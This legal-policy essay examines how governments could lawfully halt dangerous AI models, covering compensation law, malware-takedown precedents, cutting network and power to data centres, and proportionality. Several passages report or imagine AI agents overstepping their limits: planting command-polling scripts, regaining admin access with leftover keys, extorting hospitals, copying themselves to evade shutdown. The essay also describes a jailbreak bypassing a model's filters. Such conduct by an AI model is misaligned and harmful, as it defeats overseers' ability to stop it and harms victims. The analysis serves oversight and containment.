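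English judges have traditionally been reluctant to treat pure information as property. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a digital thing may be property even if it fits neither of the two traditional categories of personal property. Parliament left the courts to decide which things qualify.

A developer whose property claim looks weak may instead argue that an order restricts its speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not its weights.

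### Stopping a harmful use or acquiring the property

American governments have long been able to ban a harmful use of property without paying the owner. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas when brewing was legal, and the state later prohibited making alcohol. The building was worth about $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for anything else. The Supreme Court held in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that the state owed Mugler nothing, because it had only stopped him from using the brewery in a way the legislature considered harmful and had not taken it from him.

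The Court went further in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), upholding a Virginia order that required landowners to cut down red cedars carrying a fungus harmful to nearby apple orchards. The owners received the cost of felling the trees but no compensation for losing them. The Court reasoned that the state had to choose between the cedars and the apples, and could reasonably prefer the more valuable crop. A government could make a similar argument for shutting down a model that endangers hospitals, even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

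The result is different when the government acquires the property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal committee required raisin growers to give the government 47% of their crop in one year and 30% in the next, to keep the market orderly. When the Horne family refused, the government fined them about $480,000, the value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the demand was a taking and cancelled the fine and the penalty.

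The Hornes had conceded that the government could have banned the sale of the same raisins without automatically owing compensation. The Court admitted that a ban and a confiscation might cost a grower the same amount, but said that under the Constitution the means matter as well as the ends. It relied on an earlier case in which a landlord was owed compensation for a small cable box on a roof. By contrast, owners of Native American artefacts containing eagle feathers received nothing when Congress banned their sale, because the owners could still keep the artefacts or give them away.

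Under this rule, a complete shutdown could cost an AI developer billions and require no compensation, while confiscating a single rack of servers could require payment for the rack. The result is odd, but the rule is useful because it discourages officials from citing safety to obtain a valuable model cheaply.

The government can take over a business without changing much about how it runs. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), federal officials had held a coal company's mines for more than five months during the Second World War to avoid a strike. They required the managers to act as government agents, fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property!" The government argued that the seizure was only token, but the Court made it pay for losses caused by a wage increase the government had imposed.

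A transfer of ownership would likewise leave the models running. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI producers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that this would violate the Takings Clause. The case for compensation would be strong because the government would acquire property.

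The bump stock litigation complicates this distinction. A bump stock is a device that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2018 the federal firearms agency classified the devices as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims rejected the owners' claims for compensation, reasoning that governments can condemn dangerous goods under their power to protect the public. The Federal Circuit affirmed, holding that the owners had no property right to be free from a valid interpretation of the machine gun ban.

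But in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that bump stocks were not machine guns, and the owners revived their case. In June 2026 the trial judge allowed Slide Fire, the main manufacturer, to pursue compensation for more than 85,000 devices destroyed under the rule. He rejected the government's argument that ordering destruction is not the same as appropriating property. He has not yet awarded anything, and in August the Federal Circuit dismissed a related appeal, *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), because other claims were still undecided. The commentary *CFC govt ordering destruction of bump stocks could be a physical taking* (2026) notes that another federal court found that a state ban on the devices was not a taking.

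The case suggests that a safety order protects the government from takings claims only if it is lawful. If officials wrongly classified a model as dangerous, its developer would have a better claim than the developer of a model that met the legal definition. An order to stop the model would still be less like a taking than the bump stock rule, because nobody would have to destroy anything.

### When a temporary stop must be paid for

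A ban on using property can still become a taking if it goes too far. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts consider how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations on which the owner invested, and what kind of government action it is. Courts normally skip these factors and require the government to pay if a rule removes all economic value from land.

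A temporary stop rarely meets the stricter rule. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), planners had stopped landowners from building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while the planners studied the effects of development. The Court held that the ban was not automatically a taking because the land would regain its value when the ban ended. The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 was far shorter, so a claim based on its length alone would almost certainly fail.

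It is less certain how a court would treat an order without an end date. In the bump stock case, the government pointed out that the ban had lasted only until the Supreme Court struck it down. The judge replied that the important question was whether officials had designed the ban to be permanent. A developer could use that reasoning to argue that an open-ended order under H.R. 9917 is a permanent ban until somebody lifts it. The government would answer that the duty to preserve the weights shows that Congress expected the model to go back into service.

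The government would probably have the better argument during the first weeks of an order, but its argument would weaken if the developer repaired the model and the Secretary still refused to lift the order. Even then, the automatic rule might not apply, since the Federal Circuit has not decided whether it covers intangible property. The Supreme Court has also said that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make that property worthless.

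Under the *Penn Central* test, developers' expectations would probably favour the government. Developers have warned for years that their models could be dangerous, and a company that trains a model after Congress passes a shutdown law can hardly claim surprise. *TakeTok*, a student comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, applies the same test to bans on foreign web services such as TikTok and argues that the government need not compensate their owners.

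A developer that did win might recover less than it lost, because compensation covers the value of the property taken and usually excludes lost business. After officials bought land for a military proving ground, a family that grew and canned corn there could recover the value of its land but not of its lost business. Customers have even weaker claims. A company that had supplied airport security lost its airline contracts when the government took over screening after the September 2001 attacks, and it received no compensation because the government had not aimed the measure at those contracts.

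### When a disclosed secret must be paid for

The government can harm a developer by revealing its model's weights, even if the service keeps running. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public, so the damage is hard to reverse.

Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to get permission to sell its pesticides. The agency later used such data when it considered other companies' applications. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while a statute guaranteed secrecy. It was not a taking for data submitted without that guarantee, because Monsanto had accepted the disclosure rules in exchange for a valuable licence to sell dangerous chemicals.

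In *Horne*, the Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisins, because selling an ordinary crop is not a special benefit that the government can grant in return for part of the harvest. A state that wanted developers to hand over a model's weights before selling it would argue that advanced AI is more like a pesticide. Developers would reply that most of their customers use it to write emails and software. The government's argument is stronger for a model with serious offensive cyber abilities than for AI in general, so a law limited to such models would be easier to defend.

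Courts have rarely struck down a disclosure law for taking trade secrets. Musser knows of only one statute that a court has invalidated entirely on this ground, a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why it was a taking. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law on AI training data because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had not shown that the general disclosures the law requires threatened any secret. xAI has appealed.

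Publishing weights would be a much clearer loss than publishing a summary of training data. Musser suggests that legislators state from the start who may see submitted information and offer arbitration to decide its value if a company objects. Arbitration would make a court less likely to block the whole scheme, but the government would still have to pay.

### The European test

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights also distinguishes between controlling the use of property and depriving someone of it. A state may do either if it acts lawfully and in the public interest, and strikes a fair balance between that interest and the owner's. Depriving an owner of property without reasonable compensation normally fails the fair balance test, while controlling its use often requires no compensation.

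The European Court of Human Rights treats some physical seizures as controls on the use of property. In *Air Canada v United Kingdom* (1995), customs officers seized an airliner at Heathrow after finding cannabis on it, then returned it the same day after the airline paid £50,000. The Court treated this as a control on use and found no violation. Officials who removed a server for a week to stop an attack could therefore argue that they had controlled its use, even though an American court would call the removal a seizure.

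The European Court of Human Rights also considers the practical effect of a state's actions. In *Papamichalopoulos v Greece* (1993), the Greek navy had occupied private land for years and built a base and a holiday resort there without formally expropriating it. The owners still had title, but the Court found that the state had in effect expropriated them. A government that ran a developer's model indefinitely could not avoid compensation by leaving the company as its nominal owner.

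An interference that breaks domestic law violates the article, so the Court need not weigh the public interest against the individual's rights. In *Iatridis v Greece* (1999), officials evicted the operator of an open-air cinema and refused to return it after a court cancelled the eviction order. The Court found a violation because the refusal had no legal basis.

The Convention binds Britain and every EU member state. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds similar protection against the Commission and expressly covers intellectual property. The Strasbourg court has accepted that even a trade mark application can be a possession, but it has said less about trade secrets. Model weights would probably qualify as possessions because they have great commercial value and their owner can exclude others from them.

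### Six measures, from a stop order to state operation

The table applies American law and, except in its last row, assumes that a statute authorises the measure.

| Measure | Is a warrant needed? | Is payment due? | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop inference | Probably not, though the asset-freeze cases conflict | Probably not for a short stop | Probably lawful |
| Order to preserve weights | Probably not | Probably not | Probably lawful |
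| Demand for a copy of the weights | A warrant, or a demand the company can contest first | Likely if officials publish or use the copy; otherwise unsettled | Unsettled |
| Removal of servers | Yes, except in an emergency | Not if officials hold them as evidence; yes if they keep them for public use | Lawful with a warrant |
| The state runs the model | Yes, if officials enter or take equipment without consent, except in an emergency | Almost certainly | Lawful if the state pays |
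| Order with no statutory basis | A warrant would not supply the missing power | Only if the order also took property | Unlawful |

**An order to stop inference** is the closest to Mugler's brewery. Also requiring the company to host government monitoring equipment permanently would make the order legally riskier, because the equipment would resemble the cable box on the landlord's roof. The government could reply that it may inspect a dangerous business as a condition of letting it operate.

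**An order to preserve weights** is inexpensive to follow. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that asking internet companies to preserve a user's data was not a seizure, because the user could still access his account. A developer ordered to preserve weights would likewise keep access to them.

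The bump stock case suggests a possible claim for costs if the order turned out to be invalid. The judge allowed Slide Fire to seek the money it had spent destroying its devices, because the agency would otherwise have had to pay for the work. A developer that stored evidence for the government under such an order could make the same claim for its storage costs, though the sum would be small.

**A demand for a copy of the weights** is the hardest case. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that the Copyright Office could not require a small publisher to supply free physical copies of its books, because the publisher received no benefit in return. Copyhype, a copyright law blog, notes that the court left open how takings law would apply if the publisher could send digital copies instead. A developer that sends a copy still has the weights but loses exclusive control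 of its most valuable secret.

When an agency copies an AI system, its purpose should matter most. It is gathering evidence if it examines the copy in secret to investigate an incident, but it has acquired the system for its own use if it runs the copy to avoid paying for a subscription. The company should also have a chance to object before complying. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police demand hotels' guest records on the spot, because the hotels could not get a neutral review before complying.

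The Defense Production Act lets the president inspect a company's records, premises and property to enforce the Act, but that power may not extend to keeping a working copy of a model. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) argues that even the Biden administration's AI reporting rules stretched the statute. Keeping a copy would stretch it further. The Institute for Law & AI also said that the legality of the Pentagon's threat to use the Act against Anthropic depended entirely on what the Pentagon demanded.

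Removing servers can be lawful even when it hurts people who have done nothing wrong. In 2009 FBI agents with a warrant took computers from a Dallas data centre, interrupting the business of Liquid Motors, which managed stock for car dealers and was not a suspect. A federal judge refused to order the immediate return of its servers. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit denied compensation to a wholesaler whose medicines expired while prosecutors held them as evidence against someone else. An AI model held for a year may likewise lose most of its value as newer ones are released.

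**State operation of the model** would be the clearest form of acquisition. The Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the statutes discussed in *Youngstown*, lets the president take over a plant that fails to fill a military order, and that power is still in the US Code. It fits a factory better than a set of weights, but it shows that Congress can authorise a seizure. The government would have to pay, possibly for more than the use of the machines. When the Army took over an Omaha laundry for more than three years during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that the owner was also entitled to compensation for the customers it had lost. A developer whose customers left during a government takeover could rely on that decision.

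**An order with no statutory basis** is unlawful even if officials never touch the weights. The government's phone call to Anthropic on 12 June is an example. If Anthropic had obeyed, nobody would have seized anything, and the company would have struggled to recover its losses. The government would have said that Anthropic acted voluntarily, and federal law rarely lets a company claim lost profits from the government merely because officials exceeded their powers. The better remedy is an injunction, which the company has to seek while the order is still in force.

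## Isolating copies on machines the developer does not control

A developer can fully obey a shutdown order while copies of its model keep running elsewhere. A customer may be running one on rented servers, an AI agent may have installed one on a computer it broke into, or a thief may have taken the weights abroad. To stop those copies, officials have to find the machines and then deal with whoever controls them.

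Finding the copies of a rogue AI system could be quick or hopeless, depending on where they run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes an optimistic case in which the system has reached only a few data centres that officials can easily locate. In its pessimistic case, copies run on personal computers or across a botnet, a network of hacked machines under common control. The pessimistic case is less likely for now with the largest models, because a trillion-parameter model does not fit in a home computer's memory, but smaller models can run on a laptop.

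### Who can act against each copy

The table applies American law.

| Where the copy runs | Who can act | On what basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers | The customer, the cloud provider or the police | The rental contract, or an ordinary search warrant | The provider may not know which machines to stop |
| Hacked computers | The owner or the FBI | The owner's own rights, a remote search warrant or an injunction | The owner may not know about the break-in |
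| Computers abroad | The authorities of that country | Local law, usually after an American request | The other country may be slow or refuse |
| A computer whose owner downloaded open weights | The owner | The owner's own choice | Running the model is normally legal |

Rented machines are the simplest case. Cloud providers' terms generally let them suspend a customer whose machines are attacking others, so they don't have to wait for an official order. The customer could act even faster, but ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

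A developer has little legal power over a stolen copy. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, prohibits breaking into someone else's computer and makes no exception for a company retrieving its own property. The developer can instead turn to trade secret law, which allows a federal judge, in extraordinary circumstances, to order officers to seize whatever is necessary to stop a secret from spreading, without warning the person who holds it. The judge must then hold a hearing within seven days. Such an order would work better against a thief with one server than against an AI agent with copies on machines in 20 states.

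### Coreflood, Exchange and PlugX

The closest working precedent is malware removal, because the FBI has repeatedly stopped programs on computers whose owners had not asked for help.

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed and stole their banking details. Infected computers regularly contacted the operators' servers for instructions. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* reported more than 2 million infections. On 11 April 2011 prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 unknown operators and obtained authority to seize 29 domain names, according to Krebs on Security (2011). They relied on 18 U.S.C. §§ 1345 and 2521, which let the government ask a judge to stop continuing fraud and illegal interception of communications.

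The next day agents seized five of the operators' servers and replaced them with two of their own, according to the U.S. government's *Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). When an infected American computer connected for instructions, the substitute server sent a command that stopped Coreflood. The program started again every time the computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command. The government therefore asked for another 30 days, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction, according to the Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* (2011).

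The government stopped Coreflood under the court order without asking the owners of infected computers, but planned to uninstall it only for owners who had agreed in writing. It notified most owners through their internet providers, which could match an infected computer's network address to a customer. FBI offices began contacting the victims they could identify without the providers' help, including three airports, five banks and about 20 hospital and health care companies.

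By 22 April, contacts from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad. The government sent no stop command abroad, so much of the decline probably came from better antivirus software and from seizing the servers, which Coreflood needed to update itself and avoid detection. The stop command still gave victims time to respond. One hospital network that found the program on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers could investigate without losing more data. The FBI eventually used the substitute server to uninstall Coreflood from 19,000 computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*.

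No American law enforcement agency had asked a court for permission to control a botnet this way before, according to *In a first, feds commandeer botnet, issue 'stop' command*. Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that officials could not be sure what their command would do on other people's computers and might damage an important one. No one made this argument to the judge, because the defendants never appeared and the computers' owners were not parties.

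Ten years later the FBI went further. In early 2021 hackers used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to install web shells, small programs that let them control a server remotely. Owners removed thousands of these, but hundreds remained at the end of March. The Justice Department applied to a federal court in Texas for a warrant to search the servers remotely and uninstall the shells. According to the department's announcement (Justice Department, 2021), the FBI then copied each shell and sent a command through it that made the server delete only that file. The FBI did not repair the flaws or look for other malicious software, so hackers could still have had access to some of the servers.

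The FBI tried to notify owners only afterwards, by email or through their internet providers. TechTarget stressed in *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* that the FBI had not obtained their consent, and Alston & Bird considered the secrecy novel in *U.S. Takes Unprecedented Action to Disrupt State-Sponsored Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange*. The case for acting was that these owners had failed to remove the shells despite a month of public warnings. But the government had abandoned its 2011 practice of asking owners before deleting anything.

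The PlugX operation, led by French police and the French security company Sekoia.io, was slower and more international. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used PlugX to spy on computers since at least 2014. Once investigators controlled the server that sent PlugX instructions, they could trigger the program's self-delete function, according to ITPro's *US authorities just purged malware from thousands of devices across the world*. The Justice Department says the FBI first tested the commands to confirm that they worked, did not affect the computers' legitimate functions and collected no content. Between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, the FBI used nine warrants to delete PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

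The department announced the operation in January, when it was notifying owners through their internet providers. The Record reported that the court had allowed it to delay public disclosure until that point. Some owners may therefore have gone about five months without knowing that the FBI had deleted files from their computers. Secrecy can stop hackers from reacting, but it also prevents owners from objecting or checking for damage.

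### Remote search warrants under Rule 41(b)(6)

The Exchange warrant depended on a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Before the change, judges could authorise searches mainly within their own districts. In 2013, a federal magistrate judge in the Southern District of Texas refused to let the FBI hack a computer, partly because nobody knew which district it was in (*In re Warrant to Search a Target Computer at Premises Unknown*).

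Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6) has let a judge in a district connected to a crime authorise remote searches beyond that district in two situations:

- someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or data is;
- investigators are looking into unlawful damage to computers, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

Officers must make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant to the person whose property they searched or whose information they took. Senators Ron Wyden and Rand Paul tried to block the rule change in 2016 because it would let a single judge authorise the hacking of thousands of computers, many belonging to crime victims. The FBI has since also used the five-district provision against malicious software on home and small-office routers, as its *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* shows.

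An AI agent that spread across hacked computers could meet the second condition. Federal law defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, and an agent that installs itself secretly will usually cause damage in this sense. But the underlying offences require that a person intended at least the break-in or the damage. If a model broke into computers during a test without anyone intending it to, there might be no offence to investigate.

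Officials would rarely know at the start who was responsible, so they could still seek a warrant while they investigated. Their case for a warrant would weaken once they learned from the logs that the incident was an accident. The provision for computers whose location has been concealed would not solve the problem, because it also requires a connection to a crime. Congress could fix this by letting judges authorise remote action against a dangerous system without evidence of a crime.

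The rule also allows officers to "search" and "seize or copy" information, but does not mention deleting it or stopping a program. The government treats deletion as a form of seizure. Judges have accepted this in applications where nobody argued the other side, so an owner or developer who challenged a removal could raise a serious question about that reading.

### Where the comparison with malicious software fails

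All three operations worked because the hackers had built a way to control their programs remotely, and the FBI could use it. Model weights do not come with a delete command, but officials could send one to the software around a model if they knew how that software received instructions. For example, an OpenAI agent planted a script at Hugging Face that checked for commands every five seconds, and the FBI could have handled that script as it handled Coreflood.

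The software around a model may matter more than the model itself. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, calls this software the harness in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*. It gives the model its instructions and memory and connects it to tools. Nguyen says a harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if it loses access to the first. An agent could therefore keep running after its original model is shut down. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping such an agent. That is too pessimistic for most cases, because defenders can revoke an agent's credentials or remove its software from the computers they know about, even if they can't be certain they have found everything.

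An AI agent could also change faster than the malware in the Exchange and PlugX cases. The Exchange hackers had been active for about three months before the FBI intervened, and PlugX for about ten years. Because the programs were not changing much, the FBI could study them, test a command and go back for another warrant. An agent that noticed the first removal could change its files, use different credentials or copy itself elsewhere. In July, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

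Identification would also be harder. The FBI could delete one web shell by its unique file path without affecting anything else. If thousands of businesses lawfully run the same open-weight model, finding its weights on a computer doesn't show that officials have found the copy they are looking for. They would need evidence of what that particular copy was doing, and they might have to stop it without interrupting the owner's other work.

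A large AI model is harder to hide on an old office computer than ordinary malicious software is, because it needs powerful chips and a lot of electricity. Owners of equipment this powerful tend to notice when someone else is using it, and officials have fewer owners to call.

### Cutting a site off from the network

If officials know which building a system is in but cannot stop the software, they may try to cut the building's connections. Cutting them is the second-to-last step on the escalation ladder in the Brown University paper, and Colgan and colleagues doubt that existing law is suited to it.

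In a scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a cyber firm loses control of its agent, which spends several weeks breaking into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. The agent starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. The danger is deliberately moderate, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened.

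The data centre operator could unplug the firm's network cables. If the operator refused, officials would need a legal power over every carrier serving the building.

Section 706(d) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close any facility for wire communication, which probably includes the fibre cables into a data centre. The president must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. An attack by a hostile government might meet that condition, but a commercial AI agent extorting hospitals would not.

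Section 706(c) also applies in a "national emergency" short of war, but it covers radio stations and devices that emit radio waves. The president could use it to close a satellite or mobile link, though most of a data centre's traffic would continue through fibre. Congress wrote neither provision with the internet in mind, so a company would have good grounds to challenge a broad reading.

A court order to a carrier is more promising. The All Writs Act lets federal judges require third parties to help carry out a warrant. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialled, though it said judges may not impose unreasonable burdens. An order to disconnect one customer would be much easier to defend than one to shut down an internet exchange used by hundreds of networks.

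### Cutting off the electricity

Colgan and colleagues are more pessimistic about electricity. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a runaway system, and that the grid is at best "a weak backstop". Electricity law does not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). State rules commonly let a utility disconnect a customer without notice if equipment on the site is dangerous, but these rules are meant for hazards such as faulty wiring.

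Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the Energy Secretary emergency powers over the grid, without requiring notice or a hearing first. The emergency can arise from a power shortage or "other causes", which might include an AI attack. The Secretary can order temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, but the section does not mention disconnecting a customer. A government lawyer could argue that a power to direct deliveries includes a power to stop them, but that reading would conflict with the law's purpose of maintaining the electricity supply.

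Energy Secretary Chris Wright's January 2026 order shows how officials normally use this power. During Winter Storm Fern, he authorised two grid operators and the utility Duke Energy to tell data centres to switch on their backup generators, as Luke and Harrison describe. This could free electricity for other customers without shutting down the data centres. In an AI emergency, officials would not want the data centres to keep running.

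Section 215A of the same Act fits better if a system is attacking the grid. The president can declare a grid security emergency over a malicious electronic attack, and the Secretary can then order measures to protect the grid's reliability. The agent in the Brown scenario has broken into utilities, so the section might apply if the agent threatened to disrupt their supply, but it would not apply to an agent that attacked only hospitals.

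Even a lawful order might not stop the computers, because data centres can run on backup power when disconnected from the grid. On 22 July 2026, a power line failed in northern Virginia, and data centres using about 3,800 megawatts switched from the grid to backup generation, according to PJM, which runs the regional grid. It was the largest such event PJM had seen, after events of about 1,500 megawatts in July 2024 and February 2025. NERC's *Incident Review* records that data centre owners confirmed to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) that they had moved to backup power in the 2024 event. *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, by Data Center Dynamics, reports that about 60 sites disconnected in that event and that their demand did not return to the grid for hours.

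Data centres are designed to keep running when grid power fails. Batteries take over almost immediately, generators start, and the site "keeps computing without dropping a transaction", an engineer who designs these systems wrote in Power Magazine. To stop the machines, someone would have to disable the backup supply too, which probably means entering the building. Someone inside could instead unplug the relevant servers and leave everyone else's running. A sudden power cut would also erase the machines' working memory, including evidence of what the agent had been doing.

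In the July event, PJM lost almost 4% of its demand without warning and brought the grid back within limits in nine minutes, without significant reliability problems, so disconnecting a single data centre should be manageable in most places. Federal regulators have ordered the first enforceable reliability standards for data centres, with an initial set due by the end of 2026. Their main concern is data centres that leave the grid too readily, but they could consider emergency disconnection in the same process.

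Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told USA TODAY that cutting power or internet access to one building "could be trivially easy". He was describing the physical act, while the Brown paper is about compelling someone to do it, so the two are consistent. An operator who agrees can act in minutes. If the operator refuses, a judge can approve a warrant for the servers by telephone, and police can sometimes enter without one in an emergency. The legal gap is therefore widest for orders to utilities and carriers, and narrower when officials know which servers they want. Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route, but worry that the agent could copy itself elsewhere while officials wait for a judge.

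New legal powers would also require the technical means to carry them out. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. When people missed an opportunity to stop an agentic system, they usually lacked the technical ability rather than the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are rough. Perez proposes both an emergency power over infrastructure and a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every possible stopping point. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticize current bills for concentrating on who decides and giving too little detail on how to carry out the decision.

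### Open-weight models and foreign hosts

Officials can restrict an open-weight model but cannot recall it. Maldonado argues that a power to switch off models works fully only for closed models that a company hosts, and that governments should therefore evaluate open models before developers publish them.

After a model is published, officials can still make it harder to use. If they had the legal authority, they could order download sites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model for customers. This could have a large effect on the biggest models, which few people can run at home, but much less on small ones.

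The malware precedents would not help much with these copies, because a hacked server's owner never agreed to host a web shell, while someone who downloads a model wants it on their machine. Unless that person uses the model to commit a crime, the FBI would normally have no basis for a warrant. Congress could prohibit possession of certain weights, but police would then have to find individual users, and the law would face a free speech challenge.

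American officials need other governments' cooperation to isolate a model on foreign servers. Estonian authorities seized several older Coreflood servers at the United States' request, and France led the operation that made the PlugX removals possible. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime helps by requiring its members to maintain 24-hour contact points and to preserve data at another member's request. It does not require them to shut down a dangerous AI system, and China and Russia are not members.

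If the host country refuses, the United States could impose sanctions on the company running the model or try to block Americans' access to it. Sanctions would discourage banks and suppliers from dealing with the company. Blocking is less reliable, because users can route their traffic through another country, and it would not stop the model from attacking American computers through servers elsewhere. The most dependable defence is then for victims to repair the flaws that the model exploits, replace stolen passwords and disconnect the computers it has already entered.

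## Whether the measure is proportionate

An order can rest on a valid law, good evidence and a fair hearing and still do more damage than the danger justifies. European courts check for this with a test called proportionality, which usually has four steps:

1. The government has a legitimate aim, important enough to justify restricting someone's rights.
2. The measure can help achieve that aim.
3. No milder measure would do the job.
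4. The harm the measure causes does not outweigh its benefit.

A measure that fails any step is unlawful. A city that closes a bridge because of a weak cable has a legitimate aim, and the closure works. But if banning lorries would make the bridge safe, the closure fails the third step.

### Where the test binds

EU law requires the Commission and national authorities to act proportionately whenever they apply the AI Act. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock, the Court of Justice said authorities must choose the least onerous of the suitable measures. But it said it would overturn a complex policy choice by the legislature only if the choice was manifestly inappropriate.

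The European Court of Human Rights is more lenient toward governments that could have chosen a milder measure. It held in *James v United Kingdom* (1986) that the existence of another solution does not by itself make an interference with property unjustified. British judges apply a stricter test, often quoting the four steps in Lord Reed's judgment in *Bank Mellat*. The Treasury lost that case on proportionality as well as on notice. A majority of the UK Supreme Court held that the Treasury had not justified singling out one Iranian bank for a problem that other Iranian banks also posed.

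American law has no general proportionality test, though courts require the least restrictive means in some free speech cases. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident. It does not define "proportionate" or mention harm to customers in that clause. A judge could therefore read the clause as requiring only that a serious incident precede a serious order, which would leave out the third and fourth steps of the proportionality test. Congress could prevent this by writing those steps into the bill.

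The European test is a useful way to judge the Commerce Department's June order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though the department did not have to meet it. The test separates several disputes that the two sides tended to argue as one.

### Could the June order have achieved its aim?

Keeping a powerful hacking tool away from foreign intelligence services is plainly a legitimate aim. It is less clear which danger officials had in mind. They cited the jailbreak of Fable 5, but *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved to use an earlier Mythos model.

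These dangers require different measures, so the two halves of the order needed separate justifications. Withdrawing Fable 5 from the public would do little about a leak through one of Anthropic's Mythos partners. Withdrawing Mythos 5 would also do little about a jailbreak of Fable 5, since the partners already had the abilities that the jailbreak was supposed to unlock.

Anthropic's main defence, that other public models could find the same flaws, belongs to the second step. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that if so, the restriction did not improve security and pushed users towards models that no US authority can repair or switch off. She proposes requiring officials to show first that the capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems.

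The government did not accept that the jailbreak was trivial. David Sacks replied that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon must be serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya also found it awkward for Anthropic to call its model uniquely dangerous while calling the jailbreak trivial.

The two claims can be reconciled. Anthropic sets Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It says the Amazon technique got past the filters only for requests in that margin. On this account, the model is dangerous without its filters, but the jailbreak did not unlock its dangerous capabilities.

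That is plausible, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak despite thousands of hours of testing. But Anthropic's comparison with other models covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, not how much further a skilled attacker could have gone with the same technique. Under the second step, a measure need only make some contribution to its aim, so the order might have passed. A British court would still have asked, as in *Bank Mellat*, why officials had acted against one company if its competitors posed the same risk.

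### Milder measures

The order is weaker on the third step. Maldonado would have had the government treat the jailbreak as security researchers treat a software flaw, by telling the company in confidence and giving it a fixed period to repair its safeguards and verify the repair. Officials would escalate only if that failed, starting with extra safeguards around the ability to write exploits, or with limiting the most capable models to vetted users. She would reserve an immediate global shutdown for a credible risk of catastrophe.

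Under this scheme, officials need a way to tell a minor jailbreak from a severe one. Maldonado wants Congress to create a standard rating system, like the ones security teams use for software flaws. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The system would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A common scale would help, but governments should not let the companies set the threshold for acting against their own products.

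Maldonado's best evidence is the settlement, which restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of vetted institutions. Lutnick could presumably have included such a list in his first letter, so export law was less all-or-nothing than Lieu suggests when he says officials had "no graduated options".

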